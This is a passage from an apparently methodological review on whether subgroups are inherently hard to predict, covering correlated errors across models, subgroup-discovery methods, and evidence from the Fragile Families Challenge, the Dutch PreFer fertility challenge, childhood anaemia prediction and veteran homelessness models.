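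Choosing methods from different families therefore may not provide much independent evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

A group with high error rates will have many shared failures whether or not the methods have a common weakness. If two methods each have an error rate of 20%, they are both wrong in 4% of cases when their errors are independent and in 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If each has an error rate of 40%, they are both wrong in 16% of cases even when their errors are independent.

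Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers, which read each language model's internal activity, to test how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Correlations between pairs of models also leave out something important. Imagine three methods, each wrong about two of four people, with every pair of methods wrong together about exactly one person. The errors could follow either of these patterns:

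| Person | Methods that are wrong, pattern 1 | Methods that are wrong, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all three |
| 2 | first and second | first |
| 3 | first and third | second |
| 4 | second and third | third |

Two patterns of errors can have identical error rates and correlations even though only one includes a person whom every method gets wrong. Chen (2026) proves the general result in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models in that study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would fail about 2.3%.

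Chen also found that the share of science questions every model got wrong depended on the format. Almost none did so in multiple-choice form, but 12.7% did when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions. With enough models, at least one will usually guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. Similarly, if the outcome is yes or no, the fact that at least one of twenty methods was right about each person in B does not show that anyone could have predicted B well. The analyst should compare each method's average error over the whole group rather than pick the best method for each person afterwards.

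### Hard cases or a common weakness

If several methods fail on the same people, those people may be hard to predict, or the methods may share a weakness. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that a table of right and wrong predictions often cannot distinguish these explanations. They reanalysed the language-model data that Kim and colleagues had used, but also estimated how hard each question was. Much of the correlation between models disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. Models may seem to share errors because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones.

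But the difficulty estimates came from the same models' errors, so any weakness that all the models shared would also have counted as difficulty. Jo and colleagues show this with 57 models that predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year: 40 random forests, 15 neural networks and two logistic regressions. When they analysed only the forests, the forests' errors looked unrelated after the adjustment for difficulty, because the adjustment had in effect measured which people were difficult for random forests. The forests' errors looked correlated when the researchers added the other methods and some artificial models that were right at random.

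They also prove that this problem has no purely statistical solution. Three methods can be right or wrong about a person in eight combinations. An analyst can always invent eight hidden types of person, one for each combination, and say that the methods' errors are independent among people of the same type. This explanation fits any data perfectly, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to decide how much shared error to attribute to difficulty.

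Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain why accurate models share more errors. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Jo and colleagues do not claim that the shared errors are harmless. On one of their two datasets, they say they cannot tell which explanation is right. On the other, models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their skill at different kinds of question, which suggests a shared weakness.

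Comparing systems with people shows that three separately developed systems can all fail on cases that people find easy. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 datasets, each with predictions from three commercial systems. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In an informal check, the researchers had no trouble labelling facial expressions that every system had misread, and they concluded that how hard a case is depends on the observer.

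Models can share large errors even on questions with definite answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate 529 quantities and collected 2.5 million answers. They divided each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied between answers. The common part accounted for 91% of the error variance in a typical model. Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, too few to be the main cause of the shared errors. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may have had misleading features, but the study could not determine which.

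These studies mostly concern questions, images and recordings, so their correlations do not apply directly to groups of people. The income experiment is the most useful for an analyst choosing methods. If ten versions of boosted trees all predict a group poorly, that is little better evidence that the group is hard to predict than if one version does. A linear model, a tree-based method, a nearest-neighbour method and an expert's own predictions would differ more in what they can miss. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that a single method's errors mix the difficulty of the cases with the method's own weaknesses, so one method alone is weaker evidence still.

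### Searching for groups where two methods differ

A group like C is informative because its error depends on the method, and an analyst can search for such groups directly. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) introduces DiffSub, which looks for a rule that describes people whose outcomes differ strongly between two populations. To compare two models, an analyst can use two copies of the held-out data as the populations, with one model's errors as the outcome in the first copy and the other model's errors as the outcome in the second.

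DiffSub searches for the group s with the highest value of

G(s) × E(s) − λ·C(s)

E(s) measures how much the distribution of errors in the group differs between the two models. G(s) favours large groups. When both copies contain the same people, it is the group's share of them raised to a power γ. With γ at 0.2, a group containing 4% of people has a G of 0.53, so it needs a difference nearly twice as large as a group covering everybody would need. C(s) measures how much the errors still vary with the features inside the group, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that variation. The penalty lowers the score of groups that mix well-predicted and badly predicted people, such as the older rural men and women in the earlier search.

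DiffSub starts with a soft rule, under which people can partly belong to the group, rather than testing rules one by one. It calculates how small changes to the limits on each feature would affect the score, adjusts the limits and repeats. It gradually sharpens the boundaries until each person is either in or out, then outputs a rule such as "age 45 to 70 and 12 to 14 years of education".

Xu and Vreeken applied DiffSub to a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on the Adult income data. It found a group of people without a doctorate who had capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725. The logistic regression misclassified 20% of them and the boosted trees only 3%. About two-thirds of the group had high incomes, compared with a quarter of everyone in the data. The low error of the boosted trees shows that these people are easy to predict from the recorded features, so the logistic regression's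 extra errors came from the model itself. DiffSub searches for large differences, so the gap of 17 percentage points may be exaggerated. Xu and Vreeken say that the groups it finds are hypotheses that need confirmation.

DiffSub returns one group at a time, and its results get worse if the user sets γ or λ too high. When it searches for large differences between two models, it cannot find a group like B, where both do equally badly. Searching for small differences would not solve this, because it could also return groups that both models predict well.

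### Tests that change one thing at a time

To find out why every method fails on B, the analyst can change one part of the comparison, keep everything else fixed and see whether B's error falls.

| Change | If B's error falls | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a model to B alone | B has its own pattern, which the shared models missed | B follows the common pattern, or has too few cases to learn its own |
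| Add features | the original features lacked useful information | these features do not help, or there are too few cases to use them |
| Add training cases from B | B had too few cases | the error is irreducible, or the methods share a bias |
| Correct the recorded outcomes | faulty records caused part of the error | the records were not the main problem |
| Average the methods' predictions | the methods make different mistakes | they make the same mistakes, or the error is irreducible |

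A separate model for B can fit B's pattern, but it has no training cases from anyone else. To separate these two effects, the analyst can compare it with a control, a shared model trained on a random sample of everyone that is the same size as B. If the separate model predicts better in B than this control, cases from B improve predictions for B more than cases from other people do. If it also predicts better in B than the full shared model, the analyst should consider using it for B.

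Collecting more cases from group B can take years, but the analyst can test right away whether a shortage of training cases could explain B's higher error, by cutting group A's training cases to the number B has. If A's error then rises from 0.10 to 0.18, a shortage of that size is enough to produce most of the gap between the groups. If it rises only to 0.11, a shortage is a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because B's pattern may take more cases to learn than A's.

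Correcting outcomes works best in two steps. First, the analyst corrects only the held-out records and rescores the existing predictions, which shows how much of the error came from scoring against faulty records. Checking a random sample of B's records is enough for this step. The analyst then corrects the training records and refits the models, and any further fall in error comes from training on the corrected records.

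The effect of averaging the methods follows from an exact formula for squared error:

error of the average prediction = average error of the methods − average squared distance of their predictions from the average prediction

For example, three methods predict risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for a person who has the event. Their average squared error is 0.407. Their average prediction is 0.4, and the average squared distance of the three predictions from it is 0.047, so the squared error of the average prediction is 0.407 − 0.047 = 0.36. If the average squared distance in B is only 0.002, averaging the three methods can lower the squared error in B only from 0.197 to 0.195.

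The distance between the methods' predictions also sets a minimum for their average learning error, because people with the same features have only one true risk and predictions that differ cannot all equal it. Methods that agree can still have a large error, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7% in a typical case. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the errors had been as likely to be too high as too low. When the models could see each other's answers and revise their own, disagreement fell by 93% but the error they had in common stayed the same.

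A predictive ceiling is an estimate of the best score that any method could reach, which for squared error means an estimate of the irreducible error. If that is about 0.18 in B, the boosted trees are already close to it. If it is 0.11, a better method or more cases could remove up to 0.08 of their error. These estimates are unreliable for small groups with many features, and one based on the same methods' learning curves cannot show what all those methods have missed.

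When a model predicts a group poorly for two reasons, fixing only one may not help, so testing one change at a time can miss both. Fifty new features could contain exactly the information needed to predict outcomes in B and still raise the error there if B has only 100 training cases. Adding cases alone would not help either, because the old features lack that information. If no single change works, the analyst should try the most plausible pairs of changes. After several attempts, the analyst should make the final comparison on held-out people not used before.

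### From a score to a claim about predictability

A benchmark is a prediction task on which many methods compete, with the outcome, training data, test data and metric all fixed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses validity theory to work out what benchmark scores can support. Psychologists developed this theory to decide what they may conclude from a test score, for example whether an intelligence test supports a claim about general ability. The theory mainly holds that validity belongs to the conclusion rather than the test, so the same score can support some claims and not others.

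The analyst first states the intended conclusion and the conditions under which the scores would justify it. The next steps are to collect evidence for and against each condition and then to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For a claim that the best score on a task is close to the best possible score, Freiesleben and Zezulka give two conditions:

- The methods must be diverse enough, and the data large enough, for the best of them to come close to an optimal model.
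- Unmeasured features or a poor definition of the outcome must not be the reason for the low score.

The first condition covers much of the second premise in the argument about B. The stronger claim that the outcomes themselves are unpredictable requires the other condition. The analyst has to check both conditions within the subgroup, because a dataset of 100,000 people may be large enough for the whole population but include only 200 people from B.

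A claim about other data needs further support. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, models scored 11% to 14% worse on the new images but their ranking stayed the same. If prediction tasks about people behave similarly, the finding that boosted trees beat the linear model in C is more likely to hold elsewhere than C's exact error of 0.11.

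Freiesleben and Zezulka use the Fragile Families Challenge as a case study. They reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but accept that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor. A claim about B should be similarly narrow. The table alone shows only that three methods, with these features and this number of training cases, had errors of 0.19 to 0.20 for B. If larger samples, separate models and corrected outcomes leave the error at about 0.19, and a credible ceiling is close to that figure, then B is probably hard to predict from these features.

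## What large prediction challenges found about hard-to-predict people

A prediction challenge gives many research teams the same data and the same outcome to predict, then scores their predictions on the same held-out cases. It can therefore compare dozens of methods on each person. The Fragile Families Challenge in the United States and PreFer in the Netherlands did this for events in people's lives. In both, even the best predictions were only moderately accurate, and different teams tended to fail on the same people. But the organisers mostly analysed individual cases and groups defined by the outcome, so the results are less informative about groups known in advance.

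### The Fragile Families Challenge

The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave teams 12,942 features recorded up to age 9 for each of 4,242 families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted or the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a job training programme. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used part of the other half for a public ranking during the contest and the rest for the final scores.

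In 2017, 160 teams made valid submissions. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even these scores are slightly too high, because the organisers used the same held-out data to pick the winners and to score them.

A benchmark regression with only four variables predicted almost as well as the winning submissions and better than many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or of something similar, taken at age 9.

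### Errors followed families more than methods

Salganik and colleagues drew an error map for each outcome, with a row for each team, a column for each family, and darker colours for larger squared errors. The maps have vertical stripes because every team predicted many of the same families well and the same few badly. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. If some teams had been much better than others, the maps would have horizontal bands, and if each team had been good at different families, they would look patchy.

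Such stripes can appear even when no family is harder to predict than any other. Suppose every family has a 10% risk of eviction, and three teams predict 8%, 10% and 12% for everyone. Their squared errors are:

| Family | Team predicting 8% | Team predicting 10% | Team predicting 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evicted | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Not evicted | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

For eviction, job loss and job training, prediction errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the rest, so each affected family appears as a dark stripe on the error maps. Grades tended to be hardest to predict for children with unusually high or low averages.

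Unusual outcomes explain more of the striping when predictions stay closer to the average. If predictions are well calibrated, their standard deviation is √R² times that of the outcomes. With an R² of 0.05, this is only 22%, so a family's error depends almost entirely on how unusual its outcome was. Unusual outcomes therefore probably explain nearly all of the striping for the four least predictable outcomes. For grades and material hardship, the figure is about 45%, so real differences between families could explain more of the striping.

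An analyst could test whether hard-to-predict families were identifiable in advance by grouping families by something known at age 9 and comparing the groups' average errors. The article's main text reports no such comparison, but approved researchers could still make one because they can obtain the family data and the teams' predictions are public.

For every outcome, the two most different submissions were also closer to each other than the best submission was to the real outcomes. This is likely whenever R² is low, so it does not show that all the teams had found the same information. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and two well-calibrated submissions, each with an R² of 0.05, use unrelated information. The typical distance between them is √(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.32, while each is √0.95 = 0.97 from the truth.

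Averaging those two imaginary submissions would raise R² from 0.05 to 0.075. When Salganik and colleagues combined the real submissions, accuracy did not improve substantially. This result is better evidence that the teams had used largely the same information. It does not show whether the study's data held anything the teams had missed, and the follow-up interviews with families suggest that many relevant facts were never recorded.

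### Hundreds of outcomes and thousands of models

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 features. They tried up to 15,160 models per outcome, combining two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting features and 17 types of model, with many settings for each. They chose the best procedure on one part of the data and scored it on another, so picking the best of many did not inflate the results. They used only half of the families and are keeping the other half for a final check.

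The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the winning procedure did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For outcomes that were also in the Fragile Families Challenge, the procedure did about as well as the winning teams.

The study's main evidence on the role of method comes from comparing the winning procedure with a benchmark regression on one automatically chosen feature. The winning procedure's R² was higher by a median of only 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. The gain was 0.29 for height, for which the benchmark's one feature was the child's sex. When the researchers added height percentile at age 9, the two-feature regression matched the winning procedure.

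These results make it less likely that the Challenge teams overlooked a better standard method. They are weaker evidence about small groups, because every procedure kept at most 50 features, chosen by how strongly each was related to the outcome across the whole sample. A feature that matters only in a small group has a weak relationship overall, so every procedure might discard it.

Cantrell and colleagues sorted outcomes, not families, into categories. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the young person. The pattern held whether or not earlier surveys had measured the outcome. But the two categories contain different outcomes, so this does not show that a model predicts the same outcome better for parents than for young people.

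### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Fragile Families teams trained on outcomes for only about 2,000 families, so a lack of data might have limited their predictions. PreFer, short for Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands, largely removed that limit. Participants used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child in 2021–2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict*.

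PreFer had two datasets. One was the LISS panel, a survey with more than 30,000 variables, including whether and when people hoped to have children. It had known outcomes for only 1,382 people, 395 of them in the held-out data. The other was a set of government registers covering the income, jobs, homes, relatives, neighbours and colleagues of nearly 6 million people, but not their intentions. In the survey part, 147 participants in 41 teams made 69 valid submissions. In the register part, 12 teams made 11 valid submissions.

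| Best model | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.68–0.83) | 0.59 (0.589–0.593) |
| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 64% |
| R² | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |

According to the organisers Sivak and Stulp, the same two researchers, Emily Cantrell and Hanzhang Ren, built both winning models. Both used boosted trees.

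Much of the survey model's success came from questions about people's intentions. A regression using only the answers to these questions had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submissions beat it. Without the intention variables, the winner's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

For the registers, the winning model had an AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for a regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than the difference in F1. The winner's F1 was three times the regression's 0.19, but the regression flagged only people with a predicted risk above 50%, while the winning team chose the threshold that maximised F1.

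### Comparing the survey with the registers

The survey's higher F1 is partly due to its higher base rate. People without a new child were under-represented because researchers could count a birth that someone reported before leaving the survey, but could not be sure that others who left had remained without a new child.

Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for the training cases, which lowered the share of those cases with a new child to 15%. When they retrained the winning model, its F1 fell to 0.68. They then also removed people with a new child at random from the held-out survey data until the share was 15% there too, and F1 fell to 0.63. The 95% interval for this last score, 0.56 to 0.69, includes the register model's 0.59, so it is unclear from F1 alone which data source was better.

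When both models were scored on the same survey members, the average squared error was 0.12 for the register model and 0.09 for the survey model, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.01 to 0.05. The survey model had the lower error even though it was trained on fewer than 2,000 people and the register model on about 4 million. Other information could therefore have removed at least part of the register model's error for these people. Some groups may be under-represented in the survey panel, so the survey model may have had a small advantage from training on the same kind of people it was scored on.

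### The births that every top model missed

The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and all wrongly predicted a child for 1% of people who did not have one. The winning model missed 36% of people who had a child, so the other four models also missed more than half of the people it missed.

A model that predicted everyone's true risk exactly could miss just as many. Suppose 15 of every 100 people have a child, and 60 of the 100 have a true risk of 5%. On average, three of those 60 will have a child, which is a fifth of the 15. No reasonable threshold would flag any of the 60. The 21% figure therefore shows how many people had a child despite a low predicted risk, but not that anything about them made them harder to predict beforehand.

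The five models were also not fully independent. Two used boosted trees, one combined several standard methods, one was a transformer (a type of neural network) trained on sequences of life events, and one was a language model that read short biographies. But each biography included a prediction from a boosted-tree model, and the team attributes most of the language model's performance to that prediction. Four of the five models also relied on the same prepared file of 108 variables, either directly or through a boosted-tree prediction. Their similar results are therefore weaker evidence of a limit in the data than similar results from five independent models would have been.

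Sensitivity fell over the three years, most steeply in the first months. Sivak and colleagues suggest that data from 2020 contain fewer signs of later births. This is plausible because many people who had a child in early 2021 were already expecting it in 2020. However, these groups are again defined by the outcome, since the month of birth was not known in advance.

A flaw in the register data may also have made the earliest births easier to predict. Statistics Netherlands uses shared children to identify unmarried couples who live together, so some household records for 2020 may reflect births in early 2021. Excluding the people who could be affected lowered the winner's F1 only from 0.59 to 0.58. The overall effect is small, but it would be concentrated in the months when sensitivity was highest.

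### Combined models and larger samples

Sivak and colleagues tried combining the submissions by averaging their predictions, training new models on those predictions, and adding features from other teams to the winning models. None of these methods improved on the winners, even though some models correctly predicted people whom others missed.

More data of the same kind did not help much either. The winning register model improved little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model improved little beyond about 1,000. When the researchers cut the register model's training data from millions of people to the size of the survey's, its F1 fell by only 0.09, to 0.50.

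These learning curves describe the whole population, and a small group's curve could look different. A group that makes up 1% of the population has 1,000 people in a sample of 100,000, but about 40,000 in the full training data. Predictions for that group could keep improving over that range without visibly changing the overall score.

Another experiment gives weak evidence that very large samples can still be useful. The researchers added the register model's predictions as a feature to the survey model, which had an F1 of 0.63 without them. When the register model used only features that the survey also had, training it on 500,000 people did not improve F1, but training it on about 4 million raised F1 to 0.65. This gain of 0.02 could be due to chance because there were so few held-out survey members. Using all the register features raised F1 to 0.68.

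### A ceiling based on reproductive biology

Even a couple who want a child cannot be sure of having one within three years. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much this limits prediction by simulating a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance affect births:

1. Draw people at random from 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, partnership status and intention to have a child within three years.
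2. Give each simulated person a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age until a random age of sterility.
3. Let everyone who has a partner and wants a child try every month. Decide at random when they conceive and whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth.
4. Give nobody else a child, except for a chosen number of people with partners whose contraception fails.
5. Train a logistic regression on some of the simulated people, using only age, partnership and intention, and calculate its F1 on the others.

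If a share s of births comes from contraceptive failure, the number of such births in step 4 is s / (1 − s) times the number of planned births. The share is uncertain. An estimated 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of these follow incorrect use of contraception or none at all, which may be partly predictable.

| Births from contraceptive failure | Ceiling on F1, survey | Ceiling on F1, registers |
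|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The simulated model cannot predict contraceptive failures, so in the survey version its sensitivity falls from 98% to 83% as their share rises from 1% to 17%, while its precision stays at 91%. The register ceiling does not use the actual register features. Both versions simulate the same women, so the small difference between them probably comes from the number of simulated people (1,382 for the survey and 500,000 for the registers).

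The best real survey model also had a precision of 91%, so it fell short of the ceiling only in sensitivity, which was 66%. During the contest, the teams with high precision raised sensitivity by only 8 percentage points. They would have needed at least another 17 to reach the ceiling.

A better method probably could not close that gap with the same data. The simulation assumes that people know whether they want a child, never change their minds, start trying immediately and keep the same partner. Real couples postpone, disagree and separate, and the registers do not record intentions. The irreducible error with PreFer's features is therefore likely to be larger than the ceiling implies. However, genetic or health data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance, which would raise the ceiling for a model with those features.

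Ceilings on predictive performance probably also differ between groups, but Sivak and colleagues report only one for the whole population under each set of assumptions. To have a child within three years, a couple has about 27 months to conceive, which leaves nine months for the pregnancy. In that time, 99.8% of couples with a 20% chance of conceiving each month will conceive, compared with only 56% of couples with a 3% chance. Because fertility declines with age, older people who want a child may be much harder to predict, and more data about their income or attitudes would not change that.

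### Attempts with newer models

The PreFer submissions date from 2024. The language model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and limits on computing time restricted each biography to about three pages. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model beat a simple demographic benchmark, and that adding a tree-based model's predictions to the biographies improved its performance. These results do not show that a language model can find anything in the registers that boosted trees miss.

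*LifeSentence* (2026) applies language models to a German panel study, so its scores are not directly comparable with PreFer's. Cantrell and colleagues mention TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different data tables, as a promising alternative, but leave open how well it would predict life outcomes. Researchers can use the Dutch registers only in a secure environment without internet access, so they cannot send the records to a commercial model that runs elsewhere. Until researchers run stronger models in that environment, the similar scores in PreFer are evidence only about the methods of 2024.

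### Groups known in advance

PreFer's organisers had planned to study hard-to-predict groups. The challenge's design paper, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024), proposed testing whether all methods predict the same groups poorly or whether the groups differ by method. PreFer's *For general audience and media* page explains that poorly predicted subgroups can show where important data are missing or where researchers understand fertility less well.

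The 2026 results do not yet show which demographic groups are harder to predict, because the analysis of hard-to-predict cases divides people only by whether they had a child and in which month. Sivak and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder to predict because they are small, rarely have children or have poorer records. They give the example of migrants, whose education is more often missing from the data. They report no scores by age or migration background to test these explanations.

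The closest result to a subgroup analysis of predictive performance is a breakdown of births by the intentions people reported in 2020. People who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within one or two years. Some in the three-year group may have postponed trying, and others may have hoped to find a partner first. However, this breakdown shows how often births happened, not how well the submitted models predicted them.

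A 2023 pilot, *Fertility prediction challenge, Episode I* (Sivak, Stulp and colleagues), scored predictions by municipality, a grouping known in advance. It mapped the F1 of register-based predictions for people aged 18 to 25 alongside a map of votes for the Reformed Political Party, which suggests a link with religion. But F1 depends on the base rate. If young people in religious municipalities have children more often, F1 could be higher there even if the model was no better at telling individuals apart.

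The register data are large enough for a much more thorough analysis. A group with 1% of the held-out people would include more than 10,000 people, about 1,500 of them with a new child, so a model's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A quarter of the held-out survey members would include only about 22 people with a new child, so the margin would be about 20 points. Individual records cannot leave the secure environment, but researchers can export accuracy scores once Statistics Netherlands has checked them. They could therefore score the register submissions by age band, region and migration background, and compare calibration and squared error as well as F1.

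## Evidence from medicine, speech recognition and face recognition

Researchers in medicine, speech recognition and face recognition have tested several methods or systems on groups known in advance. For some groups, every method performed badly, so a fault in a single method is unlikely to be the cause. In other cases, one system had a large performance gap between groups and another had almost none on the same people, so the gap could not have come from the people alone.

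### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) predicted which children aged six months to five years had anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. It used household surveys of 68,856 children, with country samples ranging from 1,313 in Armenia to 9,987 in Guatemala. The features included the child's age, height and recent illnesses, the mother's education, the household's wealth and the local altitude. The paper compared logistic regression, two boosted-tree programs (XGBoost and LightGBM) and the pre-trained model TabPFN.

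When each method was trained and tested within one country, AUC varied far more between countries than between methods. The average AUC across the 16 countries ranged from 0.66 for logistic regression to 0.69 for TabPFN, while the average across the four methods ranged from 0.58 in Liberia to 0.75 in Armenia.

The researchers also trained each method on 15 countries and tested it on the remaining one. They conclude that the country again mattered more than the method, which is true on average but not everywhere:

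| AUC | Logistic regression, trained in the country | LightGBM, trained in the country | Logistic regression, trained elsewhere | LightGBM, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| Liberia | 0.529 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.584 |
| Ghana | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.569 |
| Bolivia | 0.677 | 0.661 | 0.495 | 0.658 |

When trained on data from other countries, LightGBM performed worst in Ghana. Logistic regression had some of its best results there, and did almost as well as when it was trained on Ghanaian children. In Bolivia, logistic regression ranked children no better than chance, while LightGBM did almost as well as when it was trained on Bolivian children. An analyst who ran only one of these methods could have wrongly concluded that Ghanaian or Bolivian children were hard to predict from other countries' data. The two methods' confidence intervals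 are far apart in both countries (0.65 to 0.69 and 0.55 to 0.59 in Ghana), although Brima and colleagues write that they overlapped in every country.

The study does not explain the two exceptions. Altitude may be part of the reason in Bolivia, where many people live higher than almost anyone in the other surveys. Logistic regression extends the effect of altitude in a straight line beyond the training data, whereas trees treat very high places like the highest ones in that data.

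In Liberia, no method reached an AUC above 0.61 in either test. Brima and colleagues suggest three reasons: a small sample, more missing data, and causes of anaemia that the surveys did not record, such as malaria and inherited blood disorders. Their figures are evidence against the first two. Armenia's sample had fewer children but the highest AUC, although its interval was wide. Only 36% of Liberian records lacked at least one feature, compared with 53% of all records and every Armenian record. The learning curve for Liberia also flattened early, which suggests that more data of the same kind would help little. Unrecorded causes are therefore the most plausible of the three reasons, but nobody has yet tested this by adding malaria test results to the features.

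Altitude complicates comparisons between countries. Doctors adjust the haemoglobin threshold for anaemia to altitude, so altitude helps predict anaemia partly because of how anaemia is defined, but only where altitude varies. Liberia is low-lying, which may have reduced the AUC there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the methods had AUCs of about 0.70 in the Gambia, which is also low-lying.

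The ranking of countries also depends on the metric. With TabPFN, Liberia had the lowest AUC of the 16 countries but the fourth-best Brier score, while Kyrgyzstan had the fourth-highest AUC but the second-worst Brier score.

Brima and colleagues also split the results from 13 countries by sex, age, wealth, mother's education, and urban or rural home. They found no method that consistently favoured one group, and the methods differed little within each group. But many groups were small, and they gave no confidence intervals for them. The richest fifth of households in Liberia included only 94 children, so an AUC for that group is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction. The subgroup results are therefore weak evidence that the groups were equally well predicted.

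The choice of method mattered most when training data were scarce. With fewer than about 200 children from a country to train on, TabPFN did better than the other three methods. At the smallest sample sizes, its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than logistic regression's in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and the Gambia. A small group with its own model also has little training data, so a model trained in advance, such as TabPFN, may be a good choice for it.

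### Homelessness among veterans

Pandey and colleagues scored seven models on the same test set of about 214,000 veterans. They measured each model's racial gap as the difference between its highest and lowest AUPRC across six categories, including one for veterans whose race was not recorded. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for a random forest and two language models, ModernBERT and the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

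| Prediction period | Random forest | ModernBERT | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.8 | 24.0 | 22.6 |
| 6 months | 10.3 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 9 months | 11.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 12 months | 5.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

Pandey and colleagues report that large language models had smaller racial disparities. But the ranking of these three models changes from one period to the next, and Llama's advantage over the random forest at 12 months is only 0.3 points.

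The smallest groups largely determine these gaps. At three months, ModernBERT had an AUPRC of 25.6% for American Indian veterans. The 95% interval was wide, from 6% to 56%, because only nine of them became homeless. The researchers marked such scores as unreliable but still used them to calculate the gaps. Taking the highest and lowest of six noisy scores also exaggerates the difference between groups.

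A model with a small gap between groups can also have a low score for its worst-predicted group. At 12 months, Llama had a slightly smaller gap than the random forest, but Llama's lowest group score was 2.5% and the random forest's was 5.1%. A health service that cares most about its worst-predicted group would choose the random forest.

The larger groups allow a better comparison. These are the 12-month results for the best model of each type:

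| Recorded race | Veterans | Became homeless | XGBoost AUPRC | BioClinical ModernBERT AUPRC | OpenBioLLM AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33,963 | 811 (2.4%) | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| White | 159,938 | 1,537 (0.96%) | 6.5% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Not recorded | 14,447 | 139 (0.96%) | 4.6% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

All three models had a higher AUPRC for Black veterans than for white veterans. But AUPRC rises with the base rate, and homelessness was about 2.5 times as common among Black veterans, so the higher AUPRC does not mean that the models predicted Black veterans better. AUPRC was about 3.7 times the base rate for Black veterans and six to seven times the base rate for white veterans. The base rate affects this ratio too, because a high ratio is easier to reach when the event is rare. The AUC within each group would be more informative, but the study does not report it.

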